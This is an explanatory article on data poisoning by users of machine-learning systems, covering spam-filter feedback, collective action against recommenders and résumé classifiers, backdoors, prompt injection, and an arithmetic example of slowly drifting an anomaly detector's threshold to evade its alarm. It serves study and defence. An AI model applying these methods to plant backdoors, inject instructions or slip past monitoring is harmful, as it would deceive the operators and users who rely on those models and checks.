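# Poisoning of machine-learning systems by their own users, and the attack surface inside learned models

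## How users become part of a learning system

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by supplying data or feedback chosen for that purpose. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and in many products users keep supplying examples after release. Spam filters use reports from mailbox owners, and online shops' recommendation systems use clicks and purchases. Chatbot developers collect ratings of answers and text from the public web. Anyone who contributes this data has some influence, usually tiny, on how the product behaves for everyone else.

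Poisoning by users is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on the statistical, data-based side of machine-learning systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Work on spam filters followed in 2008. The field also covers weaknesses in the trained model itself, which attackers can exploit without poisoning any data. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it. If the system learns from its users, this includes every button and text box whose input reaches the training data.

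### What happens to a click on "Report Spam"

*The War Against Spam*, a short paper by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail's filter worked when the paper was written. Its newest references date from 2007. When a user clicked "Report Spam" on a message in the inbox, Gmail treated the click as a spam label for that message from that source. Clicking "Not Spam" on a message in the spam folder produced the opposite label.

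The label first affected the sender's reputation. Google kept running counts of spam and non-spam from each source of mail, such as an internet address or a domain, and used them to compute a score. The counts included both automatic classifications and users' clicks. Google immediately treated mail from sources with very low scores as spam. Users' labels also fed a slower process, in which an in-house algorithm inferred classification rules from a large training set and calculated how much to trust each feature of a message. Google ran all incoming, outgoing and internal messages through the combined system, so a click could affect the mail of people who had never reported anything. Fifteen years later, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), written for Google, still described user feedback as "key to this filtering process".

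Some effects of a click are limited to the user's own account or device. Buttondown's *Ask a nerd* explains that moving a Gmail message to junk in Apple Mail trains the filter for that one Gmail account and also gives a signal to Apple's own spam detection on the device. Learning confined to one account harms, at worst, the user who clicked, but poisoning can harm other people when the system shares what it learns across accounts.

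Nor need every click count the same. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, designed a filter that weighs each report by the reporter's record, and simulated it offline on 30 days of reports from a large email provider. The system reduces each reported message to a signature, a short code that survives small changes of wording, so that reports of near-identical messages accumulate in one place. If $R(s)$ is the set of trusted users who have reported signature $s$, then

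$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{u \in R(s)} \text{trust}(u)$$

where each trust value lies between 0 and 1. Once the score passes a threshold, every message with that signature counts as spam. A few prompt and reliable reporters can therefore settle the fate of a mass mailing early in its run.

In *training*, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. *Deployment* puts the trained model into use on new cases, for the public or inside an organisation. *Retraining* repeats the training on newer data and replaces the deployed version. *Online learning* updates the model continually, or at short intervals, on data from its own use. *Feedback* is any signal from the model's use that goes into updating it, whether or not the user meant to teach the model.

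Operators have reasons to choose either batch or online training. Zheleva and colleagues note that training in large batches allows a wider choice of algorithms, but that adversaries may quickly defeat a filter that isn't retrained often. Online learning uses feedback immediately but is harder to tune. Google's engineers wanted speed because the source and content of a phishing campaign can change hourly, and they concluded that a good method must adapt to a relatively small number of samples. However, a filter that adapts to a few correct labels will also adapt to a few false ones, unless something other than the label distinguishes them.

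### Four channels from user to model

Users influence models through logged behaviour such as spam reports, through ratings, through text that developers collect for training, and through text that a system fetches while it answers.

| Channel | Examples | Do the weights change? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour logged in use | Spam reports, clicks, purchases | Yes, at the next update; running counts such as sender reputations can change sooner | Until newer data outweigh it or the operator removes it |
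| Ratings | Votes on a chatbot's answers | Yes, if the developer trains on them | The life of that model version, and longer if the developer reuses the ratings |
| Published text used in training | Web pages, forum posts, public code | Yes, during training | The life of the model, and possibly of other models built on it |
| Text fetched at answer time | A web page or company document | No | As long as the system keeps fetching the text |

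Systems can learn from logged behaviour, such as purchases, without users giving an opinion. *IndirectAD* (2025) studies attackers who open new shopping accounts and buy or click so that a recommender promotes a chosen item. Its threat model limits these accounts to at most 0.1% of the user base in the training data, which would be a thousand accounts for a shop with a million customers.

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour answers that people rated highly. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used such ratings to plant a false report of a stock-market fall in a model, and the effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned samples.

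Developers of large models scrape text from a wide range of public sources, so anyone who writes on those sites supplies training data, even if they never use the product. The effects of poisoning can also spread from one model to others built on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model, which other developers adapt for their own purposes, survived that adaptation and even additional safety training.

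Retrieval means fetching outside text and giving it to a model as it answers. The text changes what the system tells people without changing the model, and its influence ends when it disappears from the sources the system searches. But if the operator stores the conversation and later trains on it, the fetched text ends up in the weights.

### Poisoning, adversarial examples, prompt injection and backdoors

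These terms are easy to confuse because one person may use several of the techniques against the same product. They differ in when the attacker acts and what the attacker alters.

In poisoning, the attacker alters the data before or during training, and the training algorithm then learns different weights from it. A spammer who uses a thousand mailboxes to mark his own messages "Not Spam" is poisoning the filter. NIST's category also includes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the weights directly. Customers of a hosted service normally cannot do this, except in federated learning, where many participants compute their own updates to a shared model and send them to a central server.

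An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model produce a wrong output. The same spammer produces one when he rewords a message until it gets past the filter. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the filter handles other people's mail as before.

Prompt injection also happens after training. It is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction although its user or operator did not intend it as one. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The user can type the injected text directly, or a third party can plant it in a page or document that the model will read, in which case the user is often the victim.

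A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an attacker first plants the behaviour and later sets it off. The earliest example in NIST's account, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The classifier trained on them put any image with that patch into the chosen class. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning data, but a supplier who controls the model can also insert one.

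### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Security researchers set out these three things in a threat model, and claims about an attack mean little without one. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property that the attack violates. An attack on *availability* disrupts access to a working service, for example by making a spam filter throw out so much legitimate mail that its owners switch it off. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as classifying one campaign's spam as legitimate. An attack on *privacy* extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on output.

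The list of capabilities for predictive systems, such as classifiers, has six entries. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code, or may only have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see results. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction in which the attacker supplies examples but somebody else labels them. A spammer who only sends mail is under this limit, but one who also owns mailboxes can label messages himself. For generative systems there is also resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read. An ordinary user of a learning service typically starts with query access, control over a small part of the training data, and resource control over whatever they publish.

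In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, while in a *black-box* attack they have little or no inside information, and many *gray-box* cases fall in between. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case. *IndirectAD* assumes a more realistic attacker, who doesn't know the deployed recommender's design or parameters but collects data to train a substitute model and tests the attack on it. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they rely on interfaces that are open for normal use.

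### Permitted use and intrusion

A user may be able to poison a model with only the access the operator has granted, without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. In 2007 some Gmail users hesitated to report messages because they were unsure whether these were "really" spam. Google (2007) told them that any message they had not asked for and did not want was "spam to you", and that they should report it. That instruction makes the user the judge, so it is hard to see how any single report could break a rule. Password policies and software patches don't help here, because nobody has broken in. Removing the report button would stop the abuse, but it would also cut off the labels that the filter depends on.

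Operators give outsiders some control over training when a system keeps updating on material from outside. This weakens the argument by Vassilev and colleagues that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. The real cases they list are a chatbot, Gmail's filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept updating on outside material. Their argument still holds in part, because each outsider gets very little control.

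An attacker can pose as many outsiders by using Sybil accounts, which one party controls but which appear to belong to different people. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created them by the thousand. Google required a human to solve a puzzle before opening an account, so the spammers farmed the puzzles out to people, some paid and some unaware of whom they were helping. Services commonly forbid bulk registration, so this kind of attack may well break the rules at sign-up, but the clicks that follow still look like any other user's.

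Good conduct can be part of the attack as well. In the system of Zheleva and colleagues, a user who is among the first to report real spam gains trust, at most once per period, by the rule

$$\text{trust}_{\text{new}} = \text{trust}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1 - \text{trust}_{\text{old}})$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how easily the system grants trust. A newcomer who starts at zero and earns the reward on $n$ successive days reaches $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a trust threshold of 0.5 (illustrative values), seven days of honest reporting are enough. The same paper offers some reassurance: in its simulations with synthetic malicious users, the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker held the majority of accounts.

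### Who skews the data

Malicious users want the system to fail or to do harm. *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* (Maaroof, 2025) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into making racist statements within 24 hours. Commercial manipulators want sales, which depend on people trusting and using the recommender, so they have reason to attack its integrity but not its availability. Protesters change or withhold their data to press a demand on the operator, and may announce that they are doing so. When they agree to act together to steer a model, they form a collective.

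Some cases are hard to classify. Simon Weckert pulled 99 smartphones along a street in a handcart and turned the street from green to red on Google Maps. Maaroof lists this as poisoning, although false readings can distort a live traffic estimate without any retraining.

Ordinary users can also skew the data without trying to influence the model. The anti-spam company Cloudmark studied its own data and found that only about 40% of spam reports concerned genuine spam (*The Underused Unsubscribe*). Legitimate businesses drew more reports than pharmacy spammers did. Cloudmark's *Spam and the Human Condition* adds that daily-deal sites regularly appear among the ten most reported senders because subscribers grow tired of them, and that many people seem to use the spam button as "a sort of delete key". These figures come from a vendor, but the data of Zheleva and colleagues are also lopsided,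 with about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day and only 30,000 reports that a message is not spam. Unreported spam skews the data further. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a carelessly built training set will label most of those messages as legitimate.

None of this is strictly poisoning, since nobody chose the data in order to steer the model. But the training algorithm receives the labels without users' reasons for them, and a thousand subscribers bored with a shop's newsletter can produce the same labels as a rival with a thousand accounts. To treat them differently, an operator needs other evidence. Zheleva and colleagues suggest the age of the account and the amount of mail it sends and receives.

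## How a small coordinated group can move a model

Suppose 1,000 customers have each given a restaurant four stars out of five, and 50 people agree to give it one star. The mean falls from 4 to about 3.86. The median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, stays at 4, and would stay there even if the group grew to 999. How far a group can move a result therefore depends on both the group's size and the rule that combines the data.

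The median looks robust here partly because the honest customers all agree. If 510 of them had given five stars and 490 had given four, the same 50 ratings would lower the median from 5 to 4, while the mean would fall only from 4.51 to 4.34. Similarly, a classifier gives each input the label that the training data support best, so a small group can have much more effect where that support is thin or evenly split than where it is overwhelming.

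### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Training resembles taking a mean, but with many numbers to set instead of one. The mean is the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to the ratings. A training algorithm likewise looks for the weights that minimise the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the examples. An attacker who supplies some of the examples has a second problem wrapped around that one:

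$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{A}} \; G(\hat\theta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \,\in\, D \,\cup\, D_p} L(z,\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the honest data and $D_p$ the poisoned data. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything the attacker can submit, for instance up to 50 ratings between one and five stars. The model's weights are $\theta$, a single example is $z$, and the loss on that example is $L(z,\theta)$. Training on the combined data produces the weights $\hat\theta$, and $G$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker.

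The operator solves the inner problem, training the model, without knowing which examples are poisoned. The attacker solves the outer problem, choosing the poisoned examples, and has to anticipate the model that the operator's training will produce. Solving the outer problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate set of poisoned data. That takes a lot of computation even for someone who has the model and the honest data, and most users have neither.

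A standard approximation from statistics avoids the retraining. If a model has learned weights $\hat\theta$ from $n$ examples, adding one more example $z$ shifts the weights by about

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the rate at which the loss on the new example changes with each weight. It is large when the model fits the example badly. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on the existing data, and it measures how strongly those data constrain each weight. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives a large shift where the constraint is weak. The factor $1/n$ is the new example's share of the data. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of $G$ estimates how much the example helps the attacker.

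For the restaurant's mean, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, $H$ equals 1 and the gradient for a one-star rating is $4-1=3$. One such rating should lower the mean by 0.003, and fifty should lower it by 0.15. The true fall for fifty is 0.143, so the approximation is close, though its error grows with the size of the group. It is less reliable for large neural networks, whose loss has many minima rather than one.

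The role of $H$ suggests why unusual inputs are effective for moving a model. In a simple linear model with one weight per word, if a word occurs in one document out of a thousand, only those documents constrain its weight. A new document containing the word can therefore move that weight roughly a thousand times as far as it could move the weight of a word that occurs in every document.

Some groups want to bring the whole model to a target, and for that there is an exact answer in the simpler cases. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, considered models whose loss has a single lowest point. At the target weights, the honest data pull the model back towards their own optimum with an average gradient of length $g_0$. The group chooses data that pull the opposite way with length $g_1$. Training comes to rest at the target when the two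 pulls cancel, which requires a share of

$$a = \frac{g_0}{g_0+g_1}$$

In the restaurant example, the target is 3.857, so $g_0 = 0.143$ and $g_1 = 2.857$, and the formula gives 4.76%, or 50 out of 1,050. A smaller group is enough when the target model fits the honest data almost as well as the best one, because $g_0$ is then small. Hardt and colleagues extended this to losses with many low points, but in that case the group must be able to choose new data at every training step, as participants in federated learning can.

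### A limit that applies to every learner

Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $e$ once the malicious share of its examples reaches $e/(1+e)$. For an error rate of 5%, that share is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%.

Suppose two possible rules for labelling messages disagree on only one kind of message, which makes up a share $e$ of honest mail. An attacker who controls a share $m$ of the training examples submits only messages of that kind, all with the wrong label. The training data then contain correctly labelled messages of that kind in a share $(1-m)e$ and wrongly labelled ones in a share $m$. When these shares are equal, at $m = e/(1+e)$, the data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner still has to pick a rule, and if it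 picks the wrong one, it mislabels a share $e$ of future mail. More data or computing power wouldn't help, because the extra data would be just as ambiguous.

This is a worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly which messages are in doubt. It also concerns the error rate over all inputs. A group that wants only to promote one product or get one kind of message through a filter does not need to raise the overall error rate by 5%, so it can be far smaller.

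### Why a rare signal needs few people

Hardt and colleagues made this precise for a collective whose members add a *signal* to their inputs, such as a watermark in a video or an odd formatting mark in a résumé, and give those inputs a label of their choosing. They succeed if the trained model later assigns that label to inputs that carry the signal. Let $a$ be the collective's share of the population and $x$ the frequency of the signal in ordinary data. Against an operator who trains the best possible classifier, the success rate $S(a)$ satisfies

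$$S(a) \;\geq\; 1 - x\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a collective supplies 1% of the million résumés on a platform, it contributes 10,000 with its signal and chosen label. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand happens to contain the signal, the other 990,000 people contribute about 990 résumés with it, and in the worst case all of those carry some other label. The classifier assigns each distinct résumé the majority of its labels. Even if the 990 are placed to do the most damage, they can match or outnumber the collective's labels on at most 990 of its 10,000 résumés, so at least 9,010, or about 90%, still receive the chosen label.

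With a collective of 0.1%, there are 1,000 members against 999 ordinary résumés with the signal, and the guarantee falls to 0.1%.

The general proof uses the same counting argument. For each possible input $s$ that carries the signal, let $q(s)$ be its share of the collective's changed data and $r(s)$ its share of ordinary data. The collective can lose at $s$ only if $(1-a)\,r(s) \geq a\,q(s)$, or equivalently $q(s) \leq \frac{1-a}{a}\,r(s)$. The sum of $q(s)$ over the inputs where it loses is therefore at most $\frac{1-a}{a}$ times the sum of $r(s)$ over the same inputs, and the sum of $r(s)$ cannot exceed $x$. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives the theorem.

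A small group can change what a model learns about a rare signal because few other people's data affect it. The 50 restaurant critics competed with all 1,000 honest customers, since every rating enters the mean. The 10,000 résumé writers compete with only 990 people, because data from the remaining 989,010 don't affect what the model learns about the signal. Those data still teach the model everything else, so it keeps working normally on ordinary résumés. Security researchers would call this a backdoor, the signal its trigger, and $S(a)$ the attack success rate.

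Members often cannot change labels, because the operator or its staff assign them. They can then add the signal only to inputs that already have the desired label. Hardt and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for this case, $1 - x(1-p)/(pa)$, where $p$ is the smallest probability that any ordinary input has the desired label. The numbers below come from the two formulas and assume a guaranteed success rate of 90% and, in the last column, an illustrative $p$ of 10%.

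| Frequency of the signal in ordinary data | Members needed per million users, if they can change labels | Members needed if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500,000 | No guarantee at any size |
| 1 in 100 | 91,000 | 900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 90 |

The theorem is not reliable in practice for the case in the last row, because it assumes an operator who knows the exact frequencies in the combined data and uses them perfectly. A real training algorithm may learn nothing from ten examples in a million. The formula for imperfect classifiers includes a penalty for distance from the optimum, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in August 2024. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) starts from a finite training set instead and derives guarantees that the group's members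 can calculate.

The theorem also assumes that members are a random sample of the population before they change anything, that they all follow the plan, that no other group interferes, and that the operator does nothing to stop them, such as removing odd-looking data or training with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that it can impede collectives. The theorem expresses a collective's size as a share, although for large language models the absolute number of poisoned documents may matter more. The formula gives only a lower bound on success, so a collective below the threshold may still succeed, especially if ordinary inputs with the signal already tend to have the desired label.

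Members can also try to make a model ignore something, such as video makers who might not want length to affect a video's ranking. In the strategy of Hardt and colleagues, they leave their videos unchanged and give each one the label that would be most likely if its length were unknown. This requires statistics about the whole population, which no single user has but a large group can estimate by pooling its data. *Statistical Collusion* adds a related aim, "unplanting", or breaking the link between a signal and one particular label. This is usually harder than planting a new link because the collective has to overcome everyone whose data support the existing one. When planting, it can avoid that opposition by choosing an obscure signal.

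### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested the theorem on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag each résumé with up to ten skills from the software and IT sector, using 25,000 résumés for training and the rest for testing. Every 20 words, the collective inserted a small dash that appeared nowhere else in the data. The researchers then added the dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model chose the collective's target skill. They repeated the training more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the collective and other factors.

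When members could change both the text and the label, they consistently controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill for the model to include it among its predictions. That was 1% of all résumés (roughly 250 people) for database administrators, 2% (roughly 500) for web developers and 5% (roughly 1,250) for software developers. Even then, the target did not reliably become the model's top prediction.

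Hardt and colleagues suspected that many résumés pointed so clearly to some other skill that $p$ was close to zero. They raised $p$ by randomising a small fraction of the labels, which weakened the competing signals, and the text-only strategy became much better at controlling the top prediction. Longer training also helped the collective, as the theory predicts, because it moves the classifier closer to the optimum. The spacing of the dashes made little difference.

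These results don't match the theorem's prediction. The dash never occurred in ordinary résumés, so $x$ was zero, and the simple formula would predict complete success for even a single person. In practice, the collective needed dozens of résumés or more before the model learned the association at all. For very rare signals, then, the threshold depends on how many examples the training algorithm needs to learn a pattern, and that number can't be derived from the theorem.

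The label-changing results also assume that the group can change the labels as well as the text. They would apply to a site that trains on the skills freelancers list for themselves, but a site that pays staff to tag résumés is closer to the text-only case.

### Playlists, delivery orders and music charts

Listeners on a streaming service control their own playlists, which the service may use to train its recommender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of a strategy in which fans coordinate changes to their playlists to get little-known artists recommended more often. Changing one playlist had little effect, but changing enough of them with the same aim could raise an artist's visibility. The strategy barely affected the quality of the service, and other users' recommendations changed little. These results fit the theory, since a song that appears in few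 playlists is a rare signal. The study left an app that would tell fans what to do for future work.

In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash organised without a researcher's help, agreeing to turn down low-paid orders so that the company would have to offer more. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later built a mathematical model of the contest between drivers and platform. The drivers' power resembles that of a strike because somebody has to deliver the food, and a platform can raise its offer after a refusal without retraining anything. The campaign shows that workers will coordinate their responses to an algorithm, but it provides little evidence of how many people it takes to poison one.

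The largest documented groups are music fans. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs between 2021 and 2023, and interviewed 15 ordinary members. Each organiser helped run a club with more than 100,000 followers. The organisers developed theories of how a platform ranks content, tested and refined them, and then instructed members, who liked, reposted and replayed as directed. The groups they directed ran into the millions of people.

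Fans moved the rankings enough that companies changed their rules. In December 2020, the social network Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list after fan communities had repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main one. In 2023, the South Korean streaming service Melon stopped counting muted plays because fans had been playing songs silently on repeat. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that this tactic generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022.

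Fans need such numbers because a chart of plays works more like the restaurant's mean than like the résumé classifier. Every other listener's plays count against theirs, and using a rare signal doesn't reduce the number they need. Xiao and colleagues also describe a 2018 case that is closer to planting a signal. Activists on Reddit upvoted posts about Donald Trump in large numbers, and Google's image results came to associate him with the word "idiot". The activists only had to outnumber the people whose activity already linked that word to some other picture, not everyone who searches for Trump.

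### Mistakes, free riders and rival groups

Members of real collectives make mistakes when following instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with collectives whose members made such mistakes. They used 20,000 résumés for training and 5,000 for testing, and ran each condition 15 times. Some members inserted the wrong character, others put the right character in arbitrary places, and in some conditions they also chose a random label.

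When 0.5% of the population took part, or 100 résumés, the collective's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60% as the share of members who got both the character and the label wrong rose to half. The rate fell much less when members got only the character wrong. In general, using the wrong character did more harm than putting the right one in the wrong place.

A smaller, more careful group could beat a larger one. A collective of 0.25% with 10% of its members in error did better than one of 0.5% with 40% in error. The smaller group had about 45 members who followed the plan correctly and the larger group about 60, so the careless members of the larger group must have done positive harm. The theory of Karan and colleagues offers an explanation. They treat the mistakes as a second group with its own data. If $a_1$ is the share of people who follow the plan and $a_2$ the share who don't,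 then for an optimal classifier

$$S \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,x_2\,\Delta_2 - \frac{1-a_1-a_2}{a_1}\,x_0\,\Delta_0$$

The last term measures competition from ordinary data, where $x_0$ is the signal's frequency and $\Delta_0$ is how strongly those data favour another label. The middle term measures the same competition from members who make errors. It is zero if their data never look like the signal and grows when they produce something similar with a conflicting label. Strictly, a different character is a different signal, but a language model may treat similar characters alike. Karan and colleagues tested only innocent errors, though they note that the erroneous data could also come from infiltrators. An opponent could therefore join a campaign and deliberately use the right signal with the wrong label.

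Collectives must also persuade people to join. Someone who stays out may share in the benefits without doing any of the work, which economists call free riding. In Hardt and colleagues' model, if the burden of joining is $c$ and an outsider enjoys a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit, a self-interested person joins only when the collective's success rate $S(a)$ exceeds $c/(1-\gamma)$. With illustrative values of $c=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, that threshold is 40%. For a signal that occurs once in a thousand ordinary inputs, the theorem guarantees a higher success rate than that once the collective exceeds about 0.17% of the population. Past that size, everyone else has reason to join, so the hard part is recruiting the first 1,700 people in a million.

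Several groups may act on the same system without knowing of each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) again used a résumé classifier and found that two groups, each close to 100% successful alone, could drop to nearly 25% when they acted at the same time. Groups that use the same signal for different labels naturally interfere with each other. In some trials, however, groups that used different characters still spoiled each other's results, probably because the model did not separate the two characters well. The paper also simulated groups that gave films the highest or lowest rating to promote or demote them in a recommender. There, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

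Theorists have since worked out when groups help and when they obstruct each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) added a competition penalty to the original theorem. The penalty grows with the overlap between groups' signals and with the size of the groups that pursue a different label. In that version, allied groups could avoid harming each other but gained nothing from each other's numbers. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation and allowed for finite data.

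Suppose there are five groups of 0.3% each, and each signal they use appears in one ordinary input in a thousand. If all five plant the same signal for the same label, they count as one group of 1.5%, and the original formula guarantees about 93% success. If each plants its own unrelated signal, each counts as a group of only 0.3%, and the guarantee is about 67%. If they attach the same signal to five different labels, none has any guarantee.

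Battiloro and colleagues calculated guarantees for four groups that together made up 40% of a simulated data set of 500,000 records. When all four were similar in size and wanted the same label, the average guarantee reached 0.97. It was close to zero when similarly sized groups wanted different labels. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers on simulated data and on US census data, with two groups that together made up 30% of the records. Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, met or exceeded the guarantee in all 60 tests. Logistic regression, a simpler method, fell short in two of 60 tests, both on simulated data with a pattern that a linear model could not represent.

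These groups are far larger than those in the first experiments, which used about a hundred résumés. A guarantee for finite data has to allow for bad luck in sampling, which raises the number of records needed. In one simulation with two million records, a group with a rival needed between 31,000 and 36,000 records to be sure of even 10% success. An organiser who wants certainty in advance therefore needs far more people than one who is willing to try without it.

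### Attack or leverage

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their account, users manipulate the model because they and the firm want different things, and coordinating is a legitimate way for users to pursue their own interests. They have in mind freelancers and drivers whose work and pay depend on models they cannot inspect. Other researchers use the term *data leverage* for the power people gain by withholding or changing data that a company needs. Some social media users, for instance, share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that sharing does not lead the platform to promote them.

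Users also have money at stake. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) consider a platform that promotes an offer when its model predicts the desired label. Promotion brings extra revenue $\beta$, so members of the collective gain $\beta\,S(a)$ on average. This gain is at least $\beta/2$ if the signal's frequency in ordinary data is at most half the collective's share. Users therefore stand to gain more from steering a platform's model when the platform has more power over their income.

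A security engineer can read the same theorem as instructions for an attack. Every collective in this literature poisons the operator's training data, whatever its motives. Xiao and colleagues, who sympathize with the fans they study, still warn that such campaigns can crowd out public discussion and erode trust in a platform. The revenue formula also leaves out non-members. If the platform can promote only a limited number of freelancers, the collective's members take places from others, who may be better qualified.

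*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses authenticity to distinguish its playlist strategy from adversarial attacks. The strategy relies on real listeners who make more conscious use of their own listening, whereas adversarial attacks are often artificial and sometimes malicious. This test is useful, but only some of the strategies in the literature on collectives pass it. A fan who adds a favourite singer to her playlist gives the service accurate information about her taste. Playing a song on mute all night is much harder to defend. The résumé experiment, the main evidence that tiny groups can succeed, does worst on this test. The dash is unrelated to anyone's skills and some of the changed labels are false, so an employer who relied on the result would be misled.

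As with spam reports, the data don't show why people acted as they did. A rule that discards rare patterns backed by a sudden cluster of users will stop a fraudster, but it will also stop a drivers' campaign or the first fans of an unknown singer. The theorem can't be used to tell these groups apart, because $a$ measures only a share of the data.

The findings on coordination do, however, suggest that a fraudster has one advantage over a movement. A movement of a thousand people has to recruit them, explain the plan and cope with their mistakes. A fraudster with a thousand Sybil accounts has to create them and avoid detection, but can then run the same script on every account, so none of them free-rides or misreads the instructions.

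## Filters, recommenders and chatbots that learn continuously

An attacker with many scripted accounts can do more with them if the system updates often. When an operator trains a model only once, the attacker must submit all the poisoned data beforehand and wait for the release to see whether it worked. If the model learns continuously, or the operator retrains it every week, he can try many times. After each update, he can check how the system treats his messages or products and adjust his next inputs. He can also split a large change into small steps, so that each batch of data looks normal because earlier batches have already shifted what counts as normal.

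### A drifting threshold

Suppose a company monitors how much data one of its computers uploads each hour. The usual amount is 100 megabytes, and the software raises an alarm when an hourly total differs from a running average by more than 20 megabytes. To keep up with changes in the business, the software moves the average 1% of the way towards each total it accepts. An intruder wants to copy out files at 80 megabytes an hour, which would bring the total to 180.

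Starting at 180 megabytes would set off the alarm, so the intruder adds only 20 megabytes of meaningless traffic in the first hour. The total of 120 is just within the limit. The centre rises by 1% of the difference between it and the total, to 100.2, so the next total can be 120.2. Each hour adds another 0.2. After 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, the centre stands at 160 and the software accepts 180, though no total was ever more than 20 megabytes from the centre.

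The table compares this software with a version that averages all the totals since its installation, starting with 100 honest hours.

| Hours of added traffic | Centre, moving 1% each hour | Highest total accepted | Centre, averaging all totals | Highest total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 120 | 140 | 114 | 134 |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 122 | 142 |
| 300 | 160 | 180 | 128 | 148 |

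The attack depends on frequent updating. If the software had checked all 300 hours against the original limits and updated once at the end, every accepted total would have been 120 or lower, so the centre could not have risen above 120, or the limit above 140.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out these rates for detectors that compare each new data point with an average of earlier ones. Let $r$ be the distance at which the alarm goes off and $n$ the number of points in the detector's memory. If the memory has a fixed size, $i$ attack points can move the centre by

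$$\frac{i}{n}\,r$$

whereas if it keeps growing, they can move it by at most

$$r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, large shifts require a very large number of attack points. With a growing memory, the intruder would need about 1,900 hours, or nearly 80 days, to move the centre to 160. But such a detector also adapts ever more slowly to changes in legitimate data, which defeats the purpose of online learning. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector with a fixed memory that replaces the stored point most similar to each new one, to keep its data varied. Its centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points.

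The intruder in the example can add traffic in every hour. If he can do so only in a random share $v$ of the hours, the others pull the centre back towards 100, and the expected shift stays below

$$\frac{v}{1-v}\,r$$

That is about 2.2 megabytes at 10% of the hours, however long he continues. The full shift of 60 would require more than 75% of the hours.

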